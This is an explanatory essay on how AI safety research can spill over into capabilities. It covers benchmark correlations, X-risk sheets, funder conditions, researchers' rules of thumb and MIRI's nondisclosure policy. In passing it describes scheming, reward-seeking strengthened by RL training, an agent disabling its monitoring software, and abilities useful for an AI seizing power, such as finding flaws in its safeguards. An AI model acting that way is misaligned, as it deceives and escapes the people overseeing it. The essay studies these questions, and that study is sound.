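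That result is encouraging for the net-benefit rule, but it rests on two guesses and describes an average. A few findings probably account for most of the spillover, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggest for interpretability, so screening could be worthwhile if it caught even one of them. Christiano's estimate also measures research effort by the number of researchers, which made more sense in 2023 than it does now that AI agents do some of the research.

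### Screening a recent paper

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* is a useful test of the three rules because it is about a training method that developers use to make models more capable. Apollo is a safety organization that studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Teun van der Weij wrote the December 2026 paper with three colleagues at Apollo and one researcher each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

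The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common in a model during reinforcement learning (RL). One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, an online post about a much simpler model, describes a similar pattern, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

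Apollo Research's new focus has a clear safety purpose. *Apollo Update May 2026* announced that the organization was shifting its main effort from testing current models for scheming to working out whether and how future models will scheme. A theory of how training shapes behavior might answer that question, which tests of today's models cannot.

The announcement's opening summary does not mention spillover. The stated aim is to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. A note above the summary says that the broader judgments about how this research reduces AI risk are those of the Apollo authors, and not necessarily those of their coauthors or the coauthors' employers.

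There is good reason to think that this kind of theory can also help capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published a month earlier, uses an equation of the same general type:

push on a behavior = learning constant × how common the behavior is × its average advantage in reward

A behavior that appears in half of a model's answers and earns 0.02 more reward than average gets the same push as one that appears in 5% of answers and earns 0.2 more. The developer used this approach to suppress unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting. It also used a related equation to predict, before RL training began, how much reward a model would gain. The developer set the learning constant from a single run, and its predictions across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. This could lead to spillover by the tool route, because a company that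 can forecast gains this well could skip unpromising runs and use the computing power for better ones.

The project probably fails the minimal-spillover rule. A general theory of which traits RL strengthens applies to careful reasoning as much as to scheming, and publishing only the part about scheming would be hard. Supporters could reply that the paper doesn't present a more capable model, which would be a reasonable defense if the rule covered only direct effects on a model's scores, the kind researchers can record on an X-risk sheet (a form for assessing a safety paper's effects). But the same defense would excuse the work on induction heads, which helped other people design new architectures.

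The ratio rule can only judge a project against a specific alternative. The paper ranks below an anomaly-detection project that has almost no spillover, however much more it might teach people about scheming. It could compare well with another project on reinforcement learning, because it is aimed at misaligned traits.

The net-benefit rule depends on how much the paper adds to what developers already have. Suppose the paper yields 3 units of safety progress. If it also causes 1 unit of acceleration, it is worth doing when X is below 3. If developers had already worked out most of the useful equations, it might cause only 0.2 units of acceleration, and it would be worth doing when X is below 15. The Beam report is evidence for the smaller figure, since its developer was already using similar methods.

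Other researchers had also done some of the same safety work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), published a month before Apollo's paper, tracks a model's internal features as it learns to solve math problems. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that separates the effect of selection from other changes in a trait. A feature's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether training would strengthen or weaken it, but the size and timing of the change varied between features. If the earlier paper already provides much of what Apollo's offers, the safety gain from Apollo's paper is below 3 units too.

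The net-benefit rule favors the project unless X is very high, because the capability side of the theory was already in use and commercial developers have less reason to investigate how scheming arises. This verdict would have been harder to reach in May 2026, when Apollo announced its new agenda. The Beam report did not exist yet, so a screener would have had to guess whether developers were working on the same equations.

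## Testing whether a method improves safety or only general ability

Anyone applying a rule about spillover has to distinguish a real safety gain from the improvement that any better model would bring. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside proposed plotting many existing models' scores on a safety metric against their scores on a standard test of general ability. If the safety scores rise with general ability, ordinary progress already improves them. A line through the points gives the safety score to expect at each level of ability, and a new method gets credit only if it produces a model above that line.

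Their example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to detect when a photograph is unlike anything in its training data. The measure of general ability is the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, and the safety metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The detector scores how unusual each image looks, and AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random ordinary image. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

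More accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting anomalies. But when Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trend line to perfect ImageNet accuracy, it reached an AUROC of only about 88%, which means the detector would still misrank about 12% of pairs made up of one normal and one anomalous example. If the trend stays linear, better classifiers alone will never solve the problem, and researchers will need methods that improve anomaly detection at every level of classifier accuracy.

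The test amounts to a short calculation:

credit = change in safety score − slope of the line × change in general ability

Suppose the line rises by 0.4 points of AUROC for each point of accuracy. A method that adds 6 points of AUROC and 5 points of accuracy gets credit for 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points of AUROC. Under the minimal-spillover rule, the 5-point gain in accuracy would count against it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to report both changes, and suggest that more cautious researchers also check whether general ability stayed about the same.

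The calculation also gives 4 points of credit to a method that leaves AUROC unchanged and lowers accuracy by 10 points, although the detector is no better than before. Hendrycks and Woodside recognized that making models less capable is unlikely to help in practice, because people may not use the method. A sensible version of the test would also require the safety score to rise.

### The Safetywashing study

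Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to language models in *Safetywashing*. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks contributed the idea. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety. They tested the benchmarks themselves to see which scores a developer could raise just by building a more capable model.

Language models have no single equivalent of ImageNet accuracy, so the researchers built a general-capability score in three steps:

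1. They collected models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language understanding.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that spread the models out the most. This sum is a model's capability score.

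The researchers ran this analysis separately for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models. A single score per model captured about 78% of the variation among the base models and about 71% among the chat models. The chat model Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, 0% means that the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results for chat models:

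| Benchmark | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Solve language puzzles chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
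| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Win users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid common US stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resist computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resist jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful behavior in text adventures | −49.9% |
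| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA was therefore more closely correlated with general capability than capability benchmarks typically are with each other. It also had a correlation of 83.1% with the computing power used in training, so a company could expect a bigger training run to improve its "truthfulness" score without any work on honesty. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined could be misused in this way.

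MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure how much people like a model's answers, and more capable models usually did better on them, which supports Hendrycks's complaint about RLHF. The ETHICS result is more uncomfortable for him because he helped create that benchmark. It tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, which turned out to depend mostly on general knowledge, whereas behaving well in MACHIAVELLI's adventure games did not.

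Benchmarks in the same field often gave opposite results. In computer vision, two kinds of test both count as measures of adversarial robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while resistance to tiny, deliberately calculated changes to an image had a correlation of −41.8%.

Even two halves of one benchmark can correlate differently with capability. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people described in a text. The correlation with capability was −37.3% on questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and 76.8% on the rest, which test ordinary reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included the answerable questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result.

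Calibration shows most clearly how a metric can mix safety with ability. Let *c* be the confidence a model states and *p* the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The Brier score is then the average of

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term of the Brier score is calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which keeps only the first term. Ren and colleagues recommend removing capability from a benchmark's formula in this way, because researchers often ignore instructions about how to use a metric. In image robustness, for example, early researchers used scores that controlled for general ability, but later ones gradually returned to scores that didn't.

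The figures near the middle of the table deserve less weight than those at either end. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation beyond about 39% in either direction roughly one time in twenty. Many of the models also come from the same few families, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. We can't tell from the data whether resistance to jailbreaks gets slightly worse with capability or is unrelated to it, but they are good evidence that it did not improve much automatically with capability.

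All these numbers describe models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have changed how they train models since then, and a new training method can change how strongly a safety score correlates with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations regularly for this reason.

### What the correlations leave out

Ren and colleagues also argue from their results that if a benchmark really measures a safety property and its score rises with capability, more capable models will probably fix the problem. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist instead. This argument is reasonable for misconceptions about everyday facts but less convincing for scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check.

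GPQA was meant to help researchers study how experts could get reliable answers from AI systems more capable than themselves. The main result of such an experiment is whether the person reaches the right answer, perhaps after hearing two models argue. Ren and colleagues measured how often models answered the questions correctly on their own. That accuracy unsurprisingly rises with capability, but it doesn't show whether a particular oversight method helps the person. Their criticism does apply to researchers who use a model's GPQA accuracy as evidence of better oversight, and they say that much of the work in this area has become a search for higher scores on math and question-answering.

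They go further and argue that alignment theory, which derives present research problems from possible future dangers, is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their results show that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmarks track capability. But a theory about possible failures in far more capable systems could be right even if no benchmark in 2024 measured those failures.

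A correlation across models does not show what a particular method does. Suppose a company trains a model to reason for longer before it answers. The model resists more jailbreaks because it notices what the user is really asking for, and it also gets much better at mathematics. Someone who knew only that jailbreak resistance correlates weakly with capability would wrongly conclude that the training had not advanced capabilities. Conversely, a team might make a model much better at avoiding misconceptions without changing its other abilities, and a critic could wrongly dismiss the result because scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for this, usually rise with capability.

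An experiment can settle both cases. Researchers train the same model with and without the new method, keep the data and computing power equal, and measure safety and general ability each time. This removes the differences between models that make the Brier score misleading, and Ren and colleagues accept that the score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. They doubt that researchers would keep holding the model constant once a benchmark became popular, since the easiest way to top a leaderboard is to use a better model. That is a good objection to leaderboards, but it applies less to a funder or research director who can insist on the comparison before approving a project.

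The spillover from induction heads came later, when other people designed new architectures, so no benchmark or other experiment on the model itself would have detected it at publication. This problem is worse for interpretability than for most areas because interpretability mainly produces insights. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. They left out anomaly detection and trojans for the same reason, so their results can't confirm Hendrycks's view that those two areas have no spillover.

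### X-risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-risk sheet covers some of what a measurement misses. It is a form with 15 questions that researchers can fill in and attach to a paper. The first eight are about how the work could reduce existential risk and whether its results are likely to last. Six more deal with capabilities:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
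- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it improve any of the general abilities on Hendrycks's list, or *facilitate research* toward them?
- In people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does the safety gain come with, or result from, advances in other capabilities or in the study of AI?

The first two questions require written answers, and the other four are checkboxes. The last question lets researchers add uncertainties. Someone who read the fourth capability question carefully in 2022 might have ticked it for the induction-heads work, because a better explanation of how models learn from text could plausibly help people build better ones. The form can therefore record a delayed effect if researchers foresee it and are willing to admit it.

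Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, including their own work on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures with labels for the morality of each action. They used it to train agents that avoid immoral behavior. On the sheet, they disclosed that they had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, and accepted that this "contributes to general capabilities research". They still left the box about general abilities blank, although its list includes efficiency. They explained that the change was a minor part of the project and that other tools already offered similar speedups.

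They gave similar explanations for other papers. For a well-known paper on adversarial training, they noted that later researchers had used the technique to improve language models, but left the boxes blank because the original paper hadn't done so. For a paper on anomaly detection, they said the field might lead to better ways of choosing training data, but left the box blank because this had rarely happened so far.

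Each explanation is plausible, and the small speedup to GPT-2 probably made no difference to AI progress. Still, the people who wrote the form repeatedly identified a way their work could advance capabilities, then judged the effect too small or too indirect to count. Researchers with weaker reasons could do the same. The written answers are more useful than the checkboxes because a skeptical reader can see the explanation and disagree with it.

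One of the sheet's first eight questions is whether a method conflicts with general ability or economic value, a problem that the trendline test doesn't reveal. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked this box for adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive. They explain that such a conflict is evidence that a method isn't viable unless regulations require it. A method with low spillover may therefore be less likely to be adopted if the spillover is low because the method makes the model worse.

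### Funders' conditions

Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. A funder can discourage this by requiring applicants to distinguish between the two. The clearest example is a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science. NSF ran the program with Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and a related foundation, Good Ventures. They planned to spend $20 million over two years.

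NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics". This rule is roughly a verbal version of the trendline test. A proposal to make a medical classifier safer just by making it more accurate would be out of scope, while a proposal to make it recognize when a patient is unlike those in its training data could qualify.

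Because of the word "primarily," the exclusion still allows a project that improves safety directly and also makes the system more capable. Applicants had to describe a safety plan and explain how they would validate it, but the four special sections they had to write did not include a measurement of general performance. Reviewers had to judge where a safety gain would come from. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, though some of that work later had among the lowest correlations with capability in Ren and colleagues' study. NSF went on to announce $10.9 million in awards under the program, which it has since archived.

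Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. For research on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, one of the funder's favorite areas, the *TAIS RFP* (2025) required applicants to focus on "competent violations", in which a model skillfully pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. An agent that keeps finding new ways to disable its monitoring software would count, but one that deletes a file because it misunderstood a request would not.

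Open Philanthropy set this condition because it expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made models more capable. Ren and colleagues similarly advise working on problems that progress won't solve. The condition probably also prevents some spillover into capabilities, since the most direct way to stop a model from making mistakes is to make it smarter. But it covers only the problem a team studies, so the team can still use methods that advance capabilities. The same call invited researchers to use a model's internal workings for "capability elicitation", or getting a model to show everything it can do. Safety testers need this to find dangerous abilities, but a company could also use it to get more useful work out of a model it already has.

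Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, focused its 2026 call for proposals on measurement, with grants that can reach $5 million or more. It warns that proposals for new benchmarks are unlikely to succeed without a credible argument that the benchmarks are valid. Applicants might show that a test measures the property it is named after, that it predicts behavior in real use, or that it stays informative when developers train models to do well on it. They would struggle to show the first of these for an honesty benchmark that mostly tracked accuracy, as TruthfulQA did.

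The accompanying research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), applies similar thinking to methods. It includes the question of when oversight during training shapes the goals a model learns, and when it only improves performance on the supervised task. An answer would help separate safety gains from capability gains. But the call sets no condition on capability spillover, so a team with a valid benchmark and a convincing safety argument could win a grant for a method that also made models much more capable.

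## Rules of thumb that individual researchers follow

Most safety researchers decide alone whether to start a project, using rules short enough to remember. Few do a formal assessment first. Several of the best-known rules come from the 2023 debate about publishing interpretability research, and others from arguments about RLHF and which jobs to take.

### Aim at safety, then stop worrying

The most permissive rule is to avoid working specifically toward advancing capabilities but ignore your research's side effects on them. The participant who proposed it in the interpretability debate distinguished it from *trying not to* advance capabilities. A researcher who follows the rule doesn't check whether a project might advance capabilities by accident, on the reasoning that such accidents are rare.

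Another participant answered that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't working on weapons either. The proposer accepted that a physicist with a specific reason to think a result could lead to a bomb should perhaps keep it private, as some did with research on graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor, but thought that withholding physics in general because it might somehow help with a bomb would achieve very little. This distinction is sensible, but it changes the rule, because researchers have to think about side effects to notice a specific danger, and the rule was to stop thinking about them.

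The induction-heads work is a closer example, since its researchers weren't trying to design better architectures either. The rule works better against deliberate advances such as training GPT-3, which Christiano considers the main way safety-minded people may have sped up AI. If he is right, the rule prevents most of the harm, though it doesn't prevent occasional accidental advances.

A researcher's aim may also differ from their employer's. An interpretability researcher at an AI company may only want to understand neural networks, while the company funds the work partly in the hope of gaining a competitive edge. One participant in the debate said that an organization's incentives had been a much better guide to outcomes than a team's own goals.

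### Would it directly help a capabilities researcher?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to our understanding of models. A trick that raises a model's scores without explaining anything would fail this test. Research on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, would pass, and Nanda considers it well worth the possible spillover into capabilities.

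He limits the test to direct help because he thinks indirect effects are too hard to track. Interpretability needs many more people, including academics who are excited about capabilities, so he thinks "do no harm" is an unrealistic standard. He worries that trying to meet it will paralyze researchers.

Direct help is hard to tell from indirect help in the most important case, when a paper offers a fundamental insight that others build on. Nanda tells researchers not to worry about such insights, but he also gives induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concern him. The induction-heads paper offered that kind of insight. It explained a lot about transformers but contained no improved architecture, so a researcher who applied the test before publication would probably have approved it.

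### If it is too risky to publish, usually don't do it

This rule comes from Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, who argues that dangerous research can be misused or copied and that there is often safer work to do. He adds that people who do take on risky work should not stand to make money from it. Nanda largely agrees, and thinks most research that could directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing.

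Some researchers prefer to do the work and keep any alarming result private. Bensinger and Soares (2022), both then at MIRI, explain in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* why this is only a partial solution. They write that unpublished capabilities research still tends to bring dangerous AI closer because information leaks over time, though it may do so a lot less than published research. They would also withhold the fact that something is possible. A reader of their essay agreed, because knowing that something can be done is often the first step to working out how.

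Casper's rule is weakest for tests of dangerous capabilities. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defends training models on tasks similar to dangerous ones to learn how close they are to being dangerous. Such a test creates some of the risk it measures, and a full description of it might help someone misuse a model. But if nobody runs it, the world could be full of AI systems that would cause a catastrophe if they behaved badly, and nobody would know. Christiano compares this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and says the decision depends on weighing the benefits against the downsides.

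He also warns that researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, because they are attached to it and because the person who goes ahead with a risky project is often whoever was least worried about it. He therefore favors outside oversight. Casper's rule allows exceptions, but this tendency to underestimate risk is a good reason for researchers not to decide for themselves when an exception applies.

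### Study today's models

Christiano's rule is that safety researchers should not build bigger or otherwise better models just to study safety problems sooner. They should do the research that works on current models, design experiments that detect problems earlier, and prepare for stronger models that other people will build anyway. Bensinger and Soares agree that there is no shortage of models to study, since researchers' understanding already lags far behind what existing systems can do.

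*Anonymous advice* (2023), a collection of expert opinions published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, contains a numerical argument for delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Suppose a safety problem would take 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with an AGI to study, and that humanity has only five years after AGI arrives before someone causes a catastrophe. If progress is steady, researchers who start now need AGI to be at least ten years away. They could solve half the problem in those ten years and the other half in the five years after AGI. If AGI arrived sooner, they would work twice as fast from then on but run out of time before finishing.

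The rule can leave researchers with nothing useful to test. Christiano expected two of his favorite methods, debate between AI systems and splitting hard questions into easier ones, to start producing interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed a model about 100 times larger. He now thinks the best argument against his early work is that he could have worked on methods that suited small models while he waited for larger ones. If so, following the rule would have done little to hold back his research.

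By 2026, safety researchers were debating whether to make an exception for work that makes models better at philosophy and other reasoning without checkable answers, so that AI could take over more alignment research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) argues against this because weakness at such reasoning also holds back AI capabilities research, so fixing it would probably speed up that research too. The paper also argues that people need to be able to trust an AI before they hand safety research to it, which may be harder than making it good at the job.

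The post's main example is the instruction "let's think step by step". Adding it to a prompt looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but the post says it led to reasoning models, which were a breakthrough. A researcher who works on improving models' philosophical reasoning replied that some skills are narrow. For example, a speaker of Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, could make models much better at Ainu without making them better at anything else. This is a reasonable defense of collecting new training data on philosophy, but not of inventing new training methods, which the researcher accepts would usually work in other fields too.

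The post also recommends that people doing such work invite critics to look for ways it could cause harm, and decide beforehand how they will handle a dangerous result. Both steps would help researchers apply any of these rules, because someone who has just made an exciting discovery is unlikely to judge it well.

### Beginners and the PhD student

Nanda tells newcomers without a mentor to "chill out" and concentrate on learning and on finding out whether they enjoy the work, because their first project probably won't produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. One of 80,000 Hours' experts similarly advises students to choose the project that will teach them the most.

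A PhD is a harder case because it takes years and the student has to publish. Bensinger and Soares hold that anyone who chooses not to "burn the timeline", or use up the time left before AGI, helps the world even if nobody else does the same. A reader of their essay disagreed, citing a prospective PhD student who worried about having to do capabilities research and had been advised to at least pick something unimportant. The reader thought this was bad advice because years of avoiding important ideas would stunt the student's development. The reader also argued that OpenAI's withdrawal from AI research would cause a small but real delay, while a bright PhD student's would cause a delay of "about zero".

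The reader guessed that if the most safety-conscious 20% of capabilities researchers quit, progress would slow by 5–10%, which is roughly in line with Christiano's guess about the effect of adding researchers. The reader also worried that the remaining researchers would take warnings about AI less seriously.

Another commenter pointed out that most people's effect on solving alignment is also close to zero, so a small effect doesn't settle the question on its own. Students should compare a project's expected benefits and harms, even if both are tiny. This commenter thought most machine-learning PhDs contribute little to general capabilities because better general models soon make the work obsolete. A student can learn a lot by reproducing published results and testing how well they hold up. But in a job where promotion depends on publishing, it seems wrong to seek out the research most likely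 to bring AGI closer.

The second commenter has the better argument, partly because some students have a large effect. Daniel Fu and Tri Dao were PhD students at Stanford when they led the work that turned induction heads into a new architecture. They weren't beginners, though, and the advice to worry less makes the most sense for people who are still unlikely to produce an important result.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

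Researchers who break these rules often say that the advance was coming regardless. In *Project Proposal*, AI researcher David Krueger (2019) called this the best argument for safety researchers not to worry much about capabilities, since if you don't do a project, someone else probably will, likely within six months. He mostly agreed with the argument. Concern about capabilities had steered him away from ambitious projects that might have been very good for his career, and each time he soon saw someone else do what he had been considering.

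He still thought researchers should give these effects some weight, because as far as he knew nobody had examined the question thoroughly. People who want to continue their research have a motive to believe it does no harm, and may feel reassured because nobody around them seems worried. He proposed that one to four people spend up to two years on the question and write practical guidelines.

Even if the six-month figure is right, there is still some effect. If a technique makes the whole field 1% faster, having it six months early brings later milestones forward by about two days. That is a small effect for one project, but a hundred researchers who each make the same excuse for a similar technique would together bring dangerous AI about six months closer.

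The argument that somebody else would do the work anyway applies to a project's benefits as well as its harms. A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* told Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it had no net effect. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He is right, but doing harm sooner or in a different way matters too. If a project does more harm than good, the prospect of somebody else doing it later reduces the harm but doesn't make the project worthwhile.

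The excuse is most plausible for skills that companies are already spending heavily to improve. The researcher who defended work on philosophical reasoning in 2026 relied on it for that reason. The same researcher drew the unusual conclusion that safety researchers should worry more about abilities that would help an AI seize power but that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it. Nobody else is likely to develop these abilities within six months, so a safety project that developed them by accident could make a large difference.

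### Which jobs to take

A job can affect capabilities more than any single project. For its 2023 collection, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance capabilities, and 11 answered anonymously. It chose people with a range of views, so the number on each side is weak evidence of what the field believed.

The strictest contributors thought capabilities work mainly hastens disaster. One would allow it only when it is an unavoidable result of alignment research and stays private. Another advised taking a job at a company that neither advances the state of the art nor publishes its research. A third argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up alignment and leaves more time for it.

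Others thought people worried too much. One noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher increases the total by only 1/6,000. This person expected a larger benefit from having safety-minded people throughout the field to influence its norms, but said the argument doesn't apply to large companies or funders. Another said employees should spend about 5% of their time questioning what their company does, and should avoid becoming so dependent on the job that they can't leave.

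Several based their answer on the role. One favored junior technical jobs, where people learn a lot and contribute little, and warned against raising money for an AI company or hyping its results. Another would take a junior job to learn skills, but would take a job for influence only if it was very senior.

That contributor mainly warned about value drift, in which people's beliefs change because of those around them. Someone might join a company to learn, make friends there, and come to think the risks are overblown without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. The contributor supported taking a job to learn skills only if the person kept friends who worry about AI risk and continued reading about it.

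Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organization's guidelines on this subject were very wrong. He approves of joining a company to do safety work if you have checked that the work is real and won't advance capabilities. He objects to building frontier systems to gain experience or influence, because there are plenty of other places to learn about AI. He estimated that only hundreds, or perhaps low thousands, of people directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways. If the number is 1,000, each new recruit adds six times as large a share as the NeurIPS comparison suggests.

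When 80,000 Hours revised its guidance in 2024, it said events over the previous year had made it more concerned about frontier companies. It called a rule against work whose primary effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI "pretty reasonable", though not always decisive. It warned that most jobs at these companies, including marketing and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI. It still recommended some safety, security and governance roles, and regarded the companies as among the best places to gain experience. Mowshowitz's remaining disagreement with the guidance is mostly about people who take capabilities jobs for the experience.

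The revised guidance also rejected the excuse that somebody else would take the job. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do it worse. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent.

Safety researchers were still making different choices about working at AI companies in 2025 and 2026. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a kind of role that both 80,000 Hours and Mowshowitz could accept. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained his move from Anthropic to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued more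 broadly that effective altruism, the movement from which 80,000 Hours grew, had become too close to AI companies.

Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. If so, researchers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a safety role or a more careful employer. A safety researcher can do useful work inside such a company and still have little influence over how fast it develops AI.

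## MIRI's policy of keeping research private by default

Rules of thumb leave each researcher to decide what is safe to publish, but in November 2018 MIRI made secrecy the default for its whole staff. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the decision to the public in *2018 Update*, which several colleagues helped him write.

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of its researchers' results would stay inside the organization unless it explicitly decided to release them, which it would usually do only if it expected a specific safety benefit. A result could therefore stay private even if nobody had found anything dangerous in it. The news site Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings, in a field where researchers routinely post papers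 online for free. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

### What changed in 2018

MIRI was already cautious before it adopted the policy. In 2016 it released a paper on logical induction, an algorithm that, according to MIRI's October 2016 newsletter, learns to assign reasonable probabilities to claims, including mathematical ones, faster than it could prove them. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi can still sensibly give each digit a 10% chance. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member quoted by Soares, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, a still more abstract theory about how to make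 choices.

Until MIRI adopted its 2018 policy, its researchers worried about whether an insight was dangerous before sharing it with one another. The new policy let them tell colleagues first and decide whether the insight was dangerous only if they wanted to tell outsiders. Soares thought this would help even when the fears turned out to be "paranoid or silly".

The policy mainly protected a research program that MIRI had begun in 2017. One of its aims was to find a new basis for optimization, the process of searching for good solutions. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to reduce its errors. This works well but produces systems that people struggle to understand. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but much easier to understand and to aim at a chosen goal. It was not trying to beat existing methods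 on speed or cost. Soares described the themes of this work but wrote that MIRI would not share the technical details soon.

### Why a safety insight might help capabilities

Soares said the purpose of MIRI's research was "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of a ten-year-old who wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused about infinity, but students can now avoid the confusion by learning concepts developed since. MIRI hoped to clear up similar confusion about words such as "optimization" and "aiming", which Soares said he couldn't fully explain.

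A clearer concept can help anyone working on the same subject, whatever their purpose. Soares used two analogies to explain how this might turn out.

The first is interval arithmetic. An ordinary computer calculation takes a number and returns a number, with a small rounding error. Interval arithmetic takes a lower and an upper limit and returns limits on the answer. If a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, for instance, its square root lies between about 1.378 and 1.450. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed, but it doesn't make the calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, they would make AI safer without opening new ways to build it. MIRI should then spread them as widely as possible and especially want capabilities researchers to adopt them.

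The second is probability theory. Nobody can sort photographs of cats using probability theory alone, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. If MIRI's insights were like this, they might eventually lead to more powerful AI by a path nobody could have predicted when MIRI published them. Soares wrote that it was much less clear whether releasing such insights widely would do good.

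MIRI couldn't tell beforehand which analogy would fit. Soares argued that it is very hard to know what ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later, so MIRI should be conservative about releasing its work and accept potentially very long delays.

The probability analogy is good evidence that abstract ideas can have unexpected uses, but centuries passed between the beginnings of probability theory and modern machine learning. An idea that took that long to become useful would not bring dangerous AI closer on any timescale that worried MIRI. Induction heads are a better example, because their discovery influenced new architectures within a year. But that research was about the networks that companies were already building, whereas MIRI was deliberately looking for an alternative to them.

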